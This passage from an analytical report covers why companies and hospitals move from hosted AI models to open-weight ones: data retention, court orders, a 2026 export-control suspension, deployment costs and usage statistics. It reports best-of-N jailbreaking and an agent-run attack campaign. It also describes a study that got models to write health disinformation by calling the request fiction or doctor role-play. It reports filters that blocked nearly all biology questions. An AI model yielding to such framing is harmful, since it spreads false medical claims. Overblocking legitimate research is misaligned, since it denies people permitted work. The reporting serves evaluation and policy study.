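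Preserving data is different from disclosing it, and OpenAI stored the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. Still, a user who had deleted a chat reasonably expected it to be gone within a month. OpenAI's deletion terms have an exception for legal requirements, but the people whose chats it kept had no part in the dispute.

Whether the order applied to a customer depended more on its contract than its location. It covered European users' chats until the parties agreed to exclude them, while an American company on the Enterprise plan was exempt throughout. A small law firm on the Team plan was not exempt. If that firm had run its own model, a court could still have ordered it to preserve logs for its own lawsuits, but a newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI would not have affected it.

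### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government directive imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the restricted version of the same underlying model and has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day.

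The U.S. government treated the use of a hosted model as an export. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's letter withdrawing the controls covered "deemed" exports, which occur when a foreign national gets controlled technology, even inside the United States. Storing a customer's data in Europe, or not keeping it at all, would have made no difference to the customer's access. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes the order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to an AI model.

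Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision. The letter went to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director on 14 June. It had just over 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 a few days later. The signatories argued that other leading models had the same problem Amazon's researchers had reported, and that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

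The letter probably overstated what most defenders had lost. Fable 5 already passed flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. Organisations with access to Mythos lost more. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that many had used it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Gloster also warned that a blunt restriction could "push workarounds into less transparent channels". A government order, rather than a model's refusal, would then be causing the displacement.

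It is unclear whether that happened. Customers complained and signed the letter, but there seems to be no public count of which models they used during the outage. Opus 4.8 would have been the easiest replacement, since it was on the same service, and OpenAI's models were also available. The outage was too short for most companies to buy the hardware for a large open-weight model, because the wait for chips is months, according to Cisco Talos.

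On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, although customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited slightly longer. Because Fable 5 came back with stricter cybersecurity filters, a customer who stayed with Anthropic through the outage might have had more requests refused afterwards.

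A downloaded model would have kept working, though its owner still depends on the developer for the next version.

### What hosted providers offer

Providers have several ways to answer these concerns, and each covers a different part of the problem.

| Arrangement | Where the data is kept | Who might have to hand it over | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API use | Provider's servers, usually for 30 days | Provider | Provider's systems and, in some cases, its reviewers |
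| Regional storage and processing | Provider's servers in the chosen region | Provider | Provider's systems and, in some cases, its reviewers |
| Zero data retention | Nowhere after the answer, with exceptions | Provider, which has little to hand over | Provider's systems while they answer |
| Monitoring records held by the customer | Customer's cloud account | Customer, and possibly the cloud company | Customer's staff and the provider's automated monitoring |
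| Confidential computing | Depends on the service | Whoever runs the service, but only in encrypted form | Software that the customer has checked |
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | User's premises | User | User |

OpenAI offers data residency in ten regions for its API, but in seven of them, including the UK, Canada and Japan, it promises only to store data locally and may process prompts elsewhere and hold them there temporarily. Local processing is available in the United States, in Europe and, for a few models, in the United Arab Emirates. Even in these three regions, its promise doesn't cover account details, usage statistics or the templates that tell a model how to structure its output. Cloudflare, another American company, decrypts requests to the European service within Europe.

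Zero data retention gives stronger protection against court orders, because a provider can't hand over what it never kept. A court might order a provider to start keeping such data, but the 2025 order didn't. OpenAI has to approve each customer for zero retention, and many features aren't covered, including uploaded files, saved conversations and large batches of requests, which have to be stored. Encrypted data from prompts can also stay on the machine that processed them for up to 24 hours, which speeds up repeated requests. OpenAI keeps images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law. A firm that only sends questions and receives answers avoids most of these exceptions, but a firm building an agent has to check each feature it uses.

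Neither arrangement stops the provider's machines from reading a prompt, since a model can't normally work on encrypted text. Confidential computing reduces this exposure. The processor encrypts the memory of an isolated area so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Before sending any data, the customer's software requests a signed report from the processor identifying the code running in that area, and it sends the key to decrypt the data only if the code matches what the customer expected.

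The customer still has to trust the chip's maker and the approved code. If that code copies prompts into a log, the hardware won't prevent it. Researchers have also broken several earlier designs, usually with access to the machine. A government could order the provider to change the code, though the change should show up in the signed report. The provider can also still switch the model off. A company that wants this protection and a model nobody can withdraw can run an open-weight model on rented confidential hardware.

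### Zero retention against misuse monitoring

A provider that keeps no data can check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Each variation may look unremarkable on its own. Stolen accounts are also hard to detect without stored records, because a thief's requests may stand out only against the owner's usual behaviour. In September, Anthropic described an operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

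This was Anthropic's reason for its 30-day retention rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements for traffic to the new models. Customers could keep those agreements for older models. By default no Anthropic employee could read the stored data, but a small group of reviewers could open conversations that the automated systems had flagged. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reports that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years. Anthropic acknowledged that the rule had "real costs for us with customers".

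In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system in which the customer stores its own prompts and answers and OpenAI's automated monitoring looks for patterns across them. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem, and uses that to decide whether to act against the account.

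Anthropic announced a similar system in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how records stay in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated monitoring scans them for serious misuse. Warnings go to the customer, whose staff investigate. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed deployment, the cloud company runs the monitoring instead, and the data stays within that company's environment.

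Sending warnings to the customer makes sense if someone has stolen a bank's API key, but is less useful if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic reduces this risk by choosing which organisations are eligible and by keeping its real-time filters on. These systems also don't remove the data entirely from American control. A European bank's records might be stored in an Amazon account, and the monitoring software has to be able to read them.

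Only some customers can use the strongest hosted models of late 2026 without ordinary retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets 30 days as the default for Fable 5.2. Eligible companies can have zero retention for their internal applications until they move to the customer-held system, but Anthropic may withdraw it. OpenAI offers zero retention for its frontier models to customers it approves. With written notice, it can exclude particular models from zero retention for particular customers and then keep content for safety monitoring. In cases of severe risk, its staff may read what the filters flag. A small company that neither provider approves has to accept retention, use an older Claude model if its existing agreement allows zero retention, or look elsewhere.

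### Where the customers went

Microsoft reacted to Anthropic's retention rule within a day. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that the company was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, Microsoft told staff to use its own alternatives, and models from other partners remained available. Its staff therefore moved from one hosted model to others, though few companies are better equipped to run an open-weight model themselves.

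Other large companies kept using hosted models but limited which ones employees could use and for which tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which summarises a report by The Information. They mainly feared that a laboratory would learn from their trade secrets, though OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't train on business customers' data by default. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir have publicly warned companies about this risk, but both companies sell products that compete with the laboratories or offer customers another way to use AI.

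Many regulated companies stayed with Anthropic and negotiated. More than 100 customers helped design a monitoring system that lets customers hold the records, and the discussions included every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The payments company Stripe said the system would let it use Anthropic's most capable models while keeping conversation logs in its own Amazon account. The published endorsements show that some companies with strict confidentiality duties will accept a hosted model if they can hold the records, but Anthropic chose which endorsements to publish, so they don't show how many customers it lost.

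There is less evidence that companies are moving to open-weight models because of foreign law, court orders or outages. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that companies are looking for "sovereign AI", meaning control over their own models, chips or cloud systems. Brooke Hopkins, founder of the voice AI company Coval, said her company was talking a lot about data sovereignty. An adviser who works closely with Anthropic said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the retention rule. These accounts show interest and anger, but a company discussing open models may still decide that a better contract is enough.

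SRLabs, which reviews code on a laptop, is a clearer example of a company moving for confidentiality, although it cited its clients' wishes rather than a particular foreign law. Hospitals that keep patient records on their own servers also have a legal reason. For most other companies, the cost of running a model is a strong reason to stay with a provider. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer at the security consultancy Optiv, told Forlini that a company bringing AI in-house is "trading control for responsibility".

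## Hospitals that run open-weight models on their own servers

Since early 2025, hundreds of Chinese hospitals have announced that they run open-weight models, many of them on their own servers, and researchers at hospitals in Germany and Switzerland have tested local models on patient reports. Their usual reason for running models locally is confidentiality. Nobody seems to have documented a hospital switching to an open-weight model because a hosted one refused its requests. The limited evidence on refusals in medicine suggests that models rarely refuse doctors' ordinary clinical questions.

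### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals for announcements about DeepSeek's models. The first installation they found was on 10 February. A month later there were 37, in 33 hospitals, and by late June there were 58, in 48 hospitals.

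National counts are higher but vary. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) reports at least 300 hospitals by early March. The Wire China cites more than 755 hospitals and clinics by May. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 820 hospitals, from a search on 3 May.

A hospital's announcement that it has deployed a model doesn't show that its doctors use it. ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* summarises Chinese reporting on "all-in-one machines", which are servers sold with DeepSeek installed. Vendors often advertised a deal before adapting the machine to the customer's needs, and very few customers bought more. *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 571 Chinese medical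 professionals. About 43% said their institution had deployed DeepSeek, but 80% had never used it to help write clinical records. Some of those 80% may have used it for other work. The survey recruited people through professional networks and online platforms, so it may not represent doctors in general.

The hospitals planned to use the models for clinical care as well as paperwork. Of the 58 installations that Jiang and colleagues found, 60% were meant to help with diagnosis and 40% to recommend treatments or drugs. Half were for clinical records, and nearly half for booking appointments.

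Some of the reported benefits are hard to check. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) describes a 40-fold gain in the efficiency of patient follow-up. The Wire China reports a similar gain at a hospital in Xuzhou, where robots that phone patients supposedly cut seven hours of work to ten minutes, but that figure comes from the hospital itself.

At least 37 of the 58 installations were private, and the announcements for the other 21 didn't specify. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the preference for local installation partly to government policy and partly to the difficulty of removing identifying details from patient records. Two of the researchers work for Digital Health China Technologies, which builds medical models with hospitals. *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology*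 (Chang, Xu and Wei, 2025), a letter from neurosurgeons at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, names privacy, cost and interpretability as the main obstacles to using language models in clinics, and presents DeepSeek as a way around them.

Hospitals probably also adopted DeepSeek partly because it was fashionable. Jiang and colleagues suggest that social media pressured them to adopt it quickly so that they wouldn't look backward. The government had also encouraged hospitals to use AI, publishing a guide in 2024 that listed 84 possible applications.

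Most of these hospitals were probably adopting their first language model rather than replacing a hosted one, because few hospitals anywhere used language models in routine care before 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't offer their services directly in mainland China. But the hospitals could have used DeepSeek's hosted service, which offered the same model without buying hardware. Their choice to install it locally suggests that they wanted control over the data or the freedom to adapt the model, not just a cheap and capable one.

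The best-known warning appeared in the medical journal JAMA in April 2025, in a paper co-written by Wong Tien Yin, an ophthalmologist who heads Tsinghua University's medical schools. According to The Star, Wong and his colleagues warned that DeepSeek produced plausible but false statements, that some doctors might rely on it too much, and that more careful doctors would have to check its answers when time was short. They also noted that local installation "shifts security responsibilities to individual healthcare facilities", many of which lack good cybersecurity. A hospital that keeps data on its own servers for safety could therefore make the data easier to steal.

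### Tests on radiology reports

Researchers want to turn hospitals' large stores of text into tables, and most tests of local models in Europe involve this kind of work. *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,923 reports from Heidelberg's regional hospital network, all for CT scans ordered to look for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. Each model had to fill in 14 fields from each report, such as where the clot was and how much strain it put on the heart.

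The team ran 18 open-weight models on one workstation with a 48 GB graphics card, and gave the same task to four hosted versions of GPT-4. The best open-weight model, Falcon3-10b, and the best hosted one, GPT-4.1-mini, both had an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the true labels it finds. Eight radiologists who filled in the same fields scored 0.92, and a rule-based program scored 0.81.

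The tie slightly overstates how well the open-weight models did, because the best score among 18 models is more likely to reflect luck than the best among four. The median open-weight model scored 0.94 and the median hosted one 0.97, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But the weakest open-weight model, a very small version of DeepSeek, scored only 0.65. Among the better models, size predicted scores poorly, since Falcon, with 10 billion parameters, beat a version of Llama with 70 billion.

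The best method used the fixed rules first and sent a report to a language model only when the rules failed, as they did for about 14% of reports. Median accuracy was 99.8% with open-weight models and 99.9% with hosted ones. A hospital that can write such rules may therefore have little need for the strongest model.

This task was easy because the reports followed a template and the models only had to copy information from them. Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026) set a harder one at University Hospital Basel in *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*. They gave five local models free-text German reports on cancer patients' scans. They used 100 reports to improve the models' instructions and 300 to test the models. The hospital's server had eight Nvidia H200 chips, far more computing power than the workstation in Heidelberg.

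The best model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It correctly identified whether cancer had spread to a given part of the body 97.6% of the time, compared with 98.4% for people doing the same task. It was much worse at judging whether a treatment was working, with 78.3% accuracy compared with 86.0% for people. When the cancer had progressed, people recognised this in 96.7% of cases and the best models in only 77.4%. The team tested no hosted models, so the weakness may not be specific to local ones.

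Hospitals can sometimes make up for a model's small size by training it further. *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* describes an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that researchers trained on labelled reports. It ran on desktop-grade hardware and got every item right in 90.0% of reports, averaged over four types of report. That was about as good as a second human annotator. GPT-4, with no extra training, matched the human on three of the four types. An open-weight model derived from DeepSeek R1 averaged 56.8% without the extra training.

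The hosted models in these comparisons are old by the standards of late 2026. This matters little for copying fields from a template, where a score of 0.98 leaves almost no room for improvement. But for judging whether a cancer treatment is working, a newer hosted model might well be better than anything these hospitals ran.

### What patient-data law requires

HIPAA, the US law that governs how hospitals handle patient data, doesn't require them to run AI models on their own servers, although people often assume that it rules out hosted models. It may still lead hospitals to run their own. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of how models yield to users' false medical claims, states that privacy rules such as HIPAA "push clinical settings toward the self-hosted deployment" that open-weight models allow.

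The US Department of Health and Human Services advises that a hospital may store or process electronic patient data with a cloud company if the two sign a business associate agreement. This contract sets out what the company may do with the data and requires it to protect the data. The company is also directly liable under HIPAA if it uses the data in ways that neither the contract nor the law allows, fails to secure the data, or doesn't tell the hospital about a breach. The hospital must still understand the service and assess its risks.

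HHS last reviewed this guidance in January 2023, before most hospitals were considering language models, but it applies to any cloud service. It also covers companies that keep patient data, so a retention period like Anthropic's 30 days wouldn't by itself rule out a hosted model. The hospital would need an agreement that covers the particular service. A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a personal chatbot account isn't covered by such an agreement, even if the hospital has one for another product.

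Researchers already use hosted models under the rules on protected health information. *MedError*, a system for analysing mistakes in clinical data extraction, used three OpenAI models in a compliant version of Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran Llama models locally.

Hospitals can also remove identifying details from records before sending them to an outside model. Fink and colleagues used only de-identified reports, which let them test OpenAI's models through its ordinary API. Yang and colleagues submitted de-identified records from ten Chinese hospitals to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek's own hosted service. Removing these details is practical for a study of 50 patients, but harder for a system that has to read every new record as a doctor writes it.

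The EU's GDPR gives health data extra protection but lets an outside company process it for a hospital under a written contract. The company's location and exposure to foreign courts can complicate this, and national law or the hospital's own rules may be stricter. Neither the GDPR nor HIPAA generally requires a hospital to own the server.

Chinese practice is less clear. Lv and colleagues say that data must stay on the premises at the PLA General Hospital, a large military hospital in Beijing. But their recommendations for smaller hospitals include a fully cloud-based setup, where data leave the building, as long as the service meets the standards for health data. They evidently don't think the law requires every hospital to run its own model.

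### Whether local models are cheaper

The cost of running a model locally depends mostly on its size. Lv and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's full model, with 671 billion parameters, costs at least 2 million yuan a year to run (roughly $280,000). A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the full one costs 100,000 to 300,000 yuan. The estimate for the full model may be too low because it assumes 160 GB of graphics memory, while the weights alone take up about 335 GB even when compressed to four bits each.

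Hospitals' choices reflect these costs. Six of China's top 20 hospitals named the version they used, and five of those six had the full model. Among ten lower-ranked hospitals, only two had it. The other eight used smaller versions, which Lv and colleagues consider good enough for routine work such as checking records. But a patient at a smaller hospital may get advice from a weaker model, even though both that hospital and a leading one can announce that they use "DeepSeek".

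Simple work can run on much cheaper hardware. *Implementing a Resource-Light and Low-Code Large Language Model System for Information Extraction* describes a computer that reads mammography reports and was built from parts costing about 7,600 Swiss francs. That price excludes the staff who set up and maintain the system. With the standard instructions, most of the models took 41 to 45 seconds per report, and the slowest took 108. The paper also describes hosted models as ready to use and affordable.

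Fink and colleagues caution that even their single workstation is more than a typical radiology department has. Basel's server is far more expensive, since even one with eight older Nvidia chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Running a model on its own servers suits a hospital with steady work better than one with a single research project, because idle hardware still costs money. Lv and colleagues argue that cloud services can cost more in the long run, but they don't compare the two for the same workload. So there is no good evidence that hospitals generally save money by running their own models. Except where strict rules apply, as at the PLA General Hospital, hospitals seem to run their own models mainly because they prefer to keep control of the data.

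### Refusals and harmful answers

*HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question answering in nine languages, counts refusals by four hosted models. Each model received 400 open-ended questions per language. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, o4-mini refused 0.03%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. None of the models refused any questions in English or German. GPT-4o's refusals were mostly in Swahili and Zulu, where it refused 1.5% and 2.0% of questions.

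These rates are far below the 12.2% that Scale AI found among students defending computer systems. The two aren't strictly comparable, because *HealMed* counted a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information. Some questions doctors ask, such as those about lethal doses, may also be more sensitive than the benchmark's. The refusal counts don't cover open-weight models, so they can't show whether a hospital would get fewer refusals by switching to one, but with rates this close to zero, it would have little to gain.

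Refusals may be a problem for biomedical research. *HealMed*'s count didn't include Claude, whose biology filters blocked nearly every biology question in one company's tests of Fable 5. A hospital laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might therefore have the same reason as a security team to switch to a less-guarded model. There seems to be no published case of a laboratory doing so, and the hospital teams described above say they use local models for privacy, cost and control.

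Weak refusals could still do harm in medicine if people use a model to write convincing falsehoods. Yang and colleagues tested this by asking seven models to support dubious health claims, such as the claim that smoking is good for you, and to cite two scientific papers. They made 50 requests to each model. If a model refused, they said the text was for a work of fiction. If it refused again, they told it to play a doctor who writes a blog, and finally they tried the doctor prompt in a new conversation. The table shows the two DeepSeek models and the GPT model that refused most often.

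| Model | Complied with the plain request | Complied when told it was fiction | Complied later | Refused every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 74% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o with reasoning, through Copilot | 38% | 30% | 2% | 30% |

DeepSeek's models refused the plain request somewhat more often than this GPT model did, but they did worse overall because the fiction excuse worked on them almost every time. The difference is in how well the models resist a simple trick, so an honest user wouldn't notice it. Some of the claims were debatable, such as that coffee is bad for the heart, so compliance wasn't always harmful.

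Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek's hosted service in early 2025. A hospital's own copy would lack any filters that service had, so it might refuse even less. Hospital staff have little reason to request disinformation, but the weakness would matter more in a chatbot open to patients. Six of the 58 installations in China's top hospitals were for patient education.

For most hospitals, honest mistakes are probably a bigger danger than misuse. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* that models can give dangerous advice to people who ask in good faith. Yang and colleagues found no clear advantage for either kind of model in diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT model in the table each gave a fully correct diagnosis for 30 of 47 patients (64%).

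### What a hospital has to supply itself

A hospital has to test any model on its own patients' records, whether it runs the model itself or contracts out the hosting. Of the 58 announcements that Jiang and colleagues found, only 21 mentioned a test before installation, only 13 gave results, and none explained how the hospital had carried out the test. The hospitals claimed 90% to 100% accuracy for diagnosis, while published studies that compared DeepSeek with a known correct answer found 62.0% to 88.9%. The hospitals may not have exaggerated, because the studies used different cases and didn't test the hospitals' own installations, but outsiders can't tell without details of the hospitals' tests.

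Local testing can also show which kind of error a model tends to make. In Basel, gpt-oss-120b tended to miss metastases, while Llama 3.3 tended to report ones that weren't there. About a third of those it reported were false. A hospital could accept these false reports if it were looking for every patient who might qualify for a trial, because staff would check the list, but not if it wanted to count metastases without checking.

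The hospital also has to keep its own logs, since no provider will record who asked what or notice a stolen password. Jiang and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor for data breaches and give staff a way to report errors. A useful log contains prompts and answers, which include patient data, so the hospital has to protect the log as carefully as its patient records.

An open-weight model stays the same until the hospital updates it. *Why LLMs Give In* used open-weight models for its 1.2 million trials partly for this reason. But medical advice changes, and an old model may keep repeating what doctors used to recommend. Only one of the 58 announcements listed outdated knowledge as a risk. The hospital should repeat its tests each time it installs a newer version.

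Finally, someone has to check the model's answers. Only one of the top hospitals publicly stated that a doctor had final responsibility for decisions made with DeepSeek's help, though others may have the same rule without announcing it. Doctors may also need training to check the answers well. *The "DeepSeek effect" and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence* reports that, of 372 Chinese critical care physicians surveyed after DeepSeek's release, about 94% used generative AI but fewer than 14% had received any training in it.

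Chinese regulators do little to fill these gaps. Jiang and colleagues note that the country's rules mostly bind the companies that develop AI and place few direct duties on the hospitals that install it. Wong told The Wire China that nobody has clearly defined how a hospital should train, evaluate, test and monitor a model.

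## What enterprise surveys and usage figures show

Companies are moving a lot of work to open-weight models, and many say they want to keep sensitive data out of shared data centres. Surveys and usage figures give a better sense of the scale of these trends than cases from individual security teams or hospitals. But they don't separate moves caused by refusals from moves caused by price, confidentiality or interest in a new model. Most of the figures also come from companies with something to sell, or from their investors.

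### What companies say about sensitive data

Cloudian, which sells storage systems that companies install in their own data centres, paid for an online survey in February 2026 of 203 people with a say in their companies' AI strategy or spending. Cloudian (2026) announced that 91% would choose on-premises, private cloud or hybrid infrastructure over public cloud (data centres shared by many customers, such as Amazon's) for AI that handles sensitive company data.

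That 91% combines three different answers. *Data Sovereignty, Cost, and Performance* (2026) reports that only 20% chose their own premises. Another 33% chose a private cloud or "hosted private environment", which may well run on another company's machines, and 38% chose a hybrid that processes the sensitive data on-premises. The list of answers didn't include a hosted model under zero data retention. A bank that uses Claude but keeps the monitoring records in its own Amazon account could reasonably have picked "private cloud", or "public cloud with enhanced security controls", which only 8% chose.

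Cloudian also asked whether organisations had declined, delayed or scaled back an AI project because sensitive data might leave their premises or jurisdiction. According to the announcement, 58% had. The report's chart shows 20% with several affected projects and 37% with at least one. These add up to 57%, but the difference is probably due to rounding, since 41 and 76 of 203 respondents would produce all three figures. More importantly, the 58% doesn't measure how many companies moved work to another model, because it includes those that dropped a project altogether.

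The announcement opens with an even larger figure, reporting that 93% of companies have moved AI work out of the public cloud, are moving it, or are "actively evaluating" a move. Without the 13% who were only evaluating, the figure is 79%, which still includes companies partway through a move. Only 26% said they had moved significant workloads.

A larger study, NTT DATA's *Enterprise AI hits the wall* (May 2026), reports that more than 95% of respondents call private and sovereign AI important, but only 29% are prioritising sovereign AI "in a concrete, near-term way". NTT DATA, a Japanese technology services company that helps clients build such systems, presents this as a gap between what organisations know they need and what they are ready to build.

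The two percentages measure different things, however. NTT DATA's *2026 Global AI Report* (2026) defines private AI as systems in controlled environments that protect sensitive data, and sovereign AI as systems under national or regional control. The 95% covers both, while the 29% covers only sovereign AI. A company that has spent heavily on private AI and has no interest in sovereignty would count towards only the 95%, even though it has acted on everything it considers important. For the 95% figure, the press release also uses the wording "private and sovereign", while the report's web page uses "sovereign or private", which is much easier to agree with.

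NTT DATA surveyed nearly 5,000 senior decision-makers in two phases in September and October 2025. DigiconAsia, a technology news site, reports a sample of 2,567 for the findings on private and sovereign AI. That may be one of the two phases, in which case the percentages come from about half the advertised number of people. The sample would still be large, and its size matters less than the wording.

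Both companies finished their surveys months before Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule and stricter cybersecurity filters in June 2026, so the same surveys might find more concern today.

### When security favours the hosted model

Other surveys found companies choosing hosted models for security. The consulting firm McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries, and McKinsey published the first results in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was new. In McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, 63% of respondents said their organisation used an open source AI model. But 56% named security and compliance as a barrier to adopting open source AI, and 45% named uncertainty about long-term support. Among leaders who preferred proprietary tools, 72% gave "security, risk, and control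 over system" as a top reason.

These respondents and Cloudian's were probably worried about different dangers. A company may fear that a provider will read or lose its data, which is a reason to run a model itself. It may also fear that its own staff will misconfigure a server or download a corrupted model, and that no supplier will be responsible for fixing the problem. The doctors who warned in JAMA about hospitals installing DeepSeek locally were worried about this second danger. So we can't tell which kind of model a company will choose just from a survey finding that security is its main concern about AI.

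Respondents may not agree on what "open source" covers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. A respondent who applied that definition could have told McKinsey that their company uses no open source model even if it runs Llama every day.

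The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at very large companies for a January 2026 report. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report that over a third of the companies preferred closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. They were surprised that the reasons included data security. About 80% were comfortable using models directly from the laboratories instead of through a cloud company, up from about 40% in March 2024. Andreessen Horowitz discloses that it invests in OpenAI, and it didn't choose the respondents at random. The survey also predates Anthropic's retention rule.

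A company can build its own AI infrastructure and still rely on closed models. In November and December 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 515 leaders of American companies with annual revenue above $500 million. About 64% said their companies had started building "AI factories", specialised computing systems for training and running AI, on their own premises, at least on a limited scale. Yet closed models were the most used of four types, ahead of open models, customised models and AI built into packaged software. Their lead was modest, since even in technology and media, where their use was slightly above average, they had only a 34% share.

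### What companies use and pay for

Usage figures avoid some of these problems because they record what customers did. The most detailed figures come from Vercel's gateway. Vercel profits from customers who use several models, but it publishes its method.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
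| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Vaughan-Nichols calculates that a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much as one from an open-weight model. In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that a later edition of Vercel's index put the open-weight share of tokens above 70% for the first time. The share had been below 10% in December 2025.

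The spending shares are estimates, because Vercel values every token at the list price and large customers may pay less. They still show that closed models keep most of the revenue. In July, Anthropic alone took 65% of spending.

Price explains much of the growth in open-weight tokens. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows that most of the token share Google lost in July went to DeepSeek, and that the shift was concentrated in consumer products such as personal assistants. DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to a quarter by July, while Google's fell from nearly 40% to 11%. V4 Flash, DeepSeek's cheapest model, handled more tokens than all of Google's models together. The developers of these assistants may have had reasons other than price to leave Google, but refusals to analyze malware are very unlikely to have been one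 of them.

Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the average price of a token on the gateway fell another 23.2% in August. American businesses on Ramp, a spending management platform, are also looking for savings. According to Fortune (2026), the price they pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. The share of their usage that went to frontier models, the most capable ones, fell from about 53% to 45% in roughly a month.

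Companies can use frontier models less without moving to open-weight models. On Vercel's gateway in July, 85% of the tokens OpenAI gained went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. A company that replaced a frontier model with Nano would lower Ramp's frontier share, but it would still be an OpenAI customer, subject to OpenAI's filters and monitoring.

Companies that host open-weight models also report rapid growth, though these are their own figures. Constellation Research reports that Fireworks was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, about three times the volume Together AI claims over the same length of time. Fireworks said in the summer that over 95% of its traffic went to customised models, which would be about 38 trillion tokens a day. In November it announced more than 40 trillion a day for customised models alone and said this business had more than doubled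 since the summer. These statements are hard to reconcile unless at least one actual figure was far above the stated minimum.

*How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) includes that November announcement. Nathan Lambert, who maintains a public collection of data on open models, calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise". Amazon and Microsoft also host open-weight models, probably on a large scale, but Lambert hasn't seen either company publish what share of its traffic they make up. A model that runs on a company's own server sends no traffic through any gateway, so it is missing from all these totals.

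OpenRouter, another gateway, is popular with individual developers. Tunguz, a venture investor, puts the open-weight share there at 69.1% of the tokens whose model could be classified. In early December 2026, one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. That was 28% less than the week before, but still more than the next nine models combined. A single model can therefore change the open-weight share by several points within days, regardless of how AI labs handle refusals.

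### Why a rising share doesn't count departures

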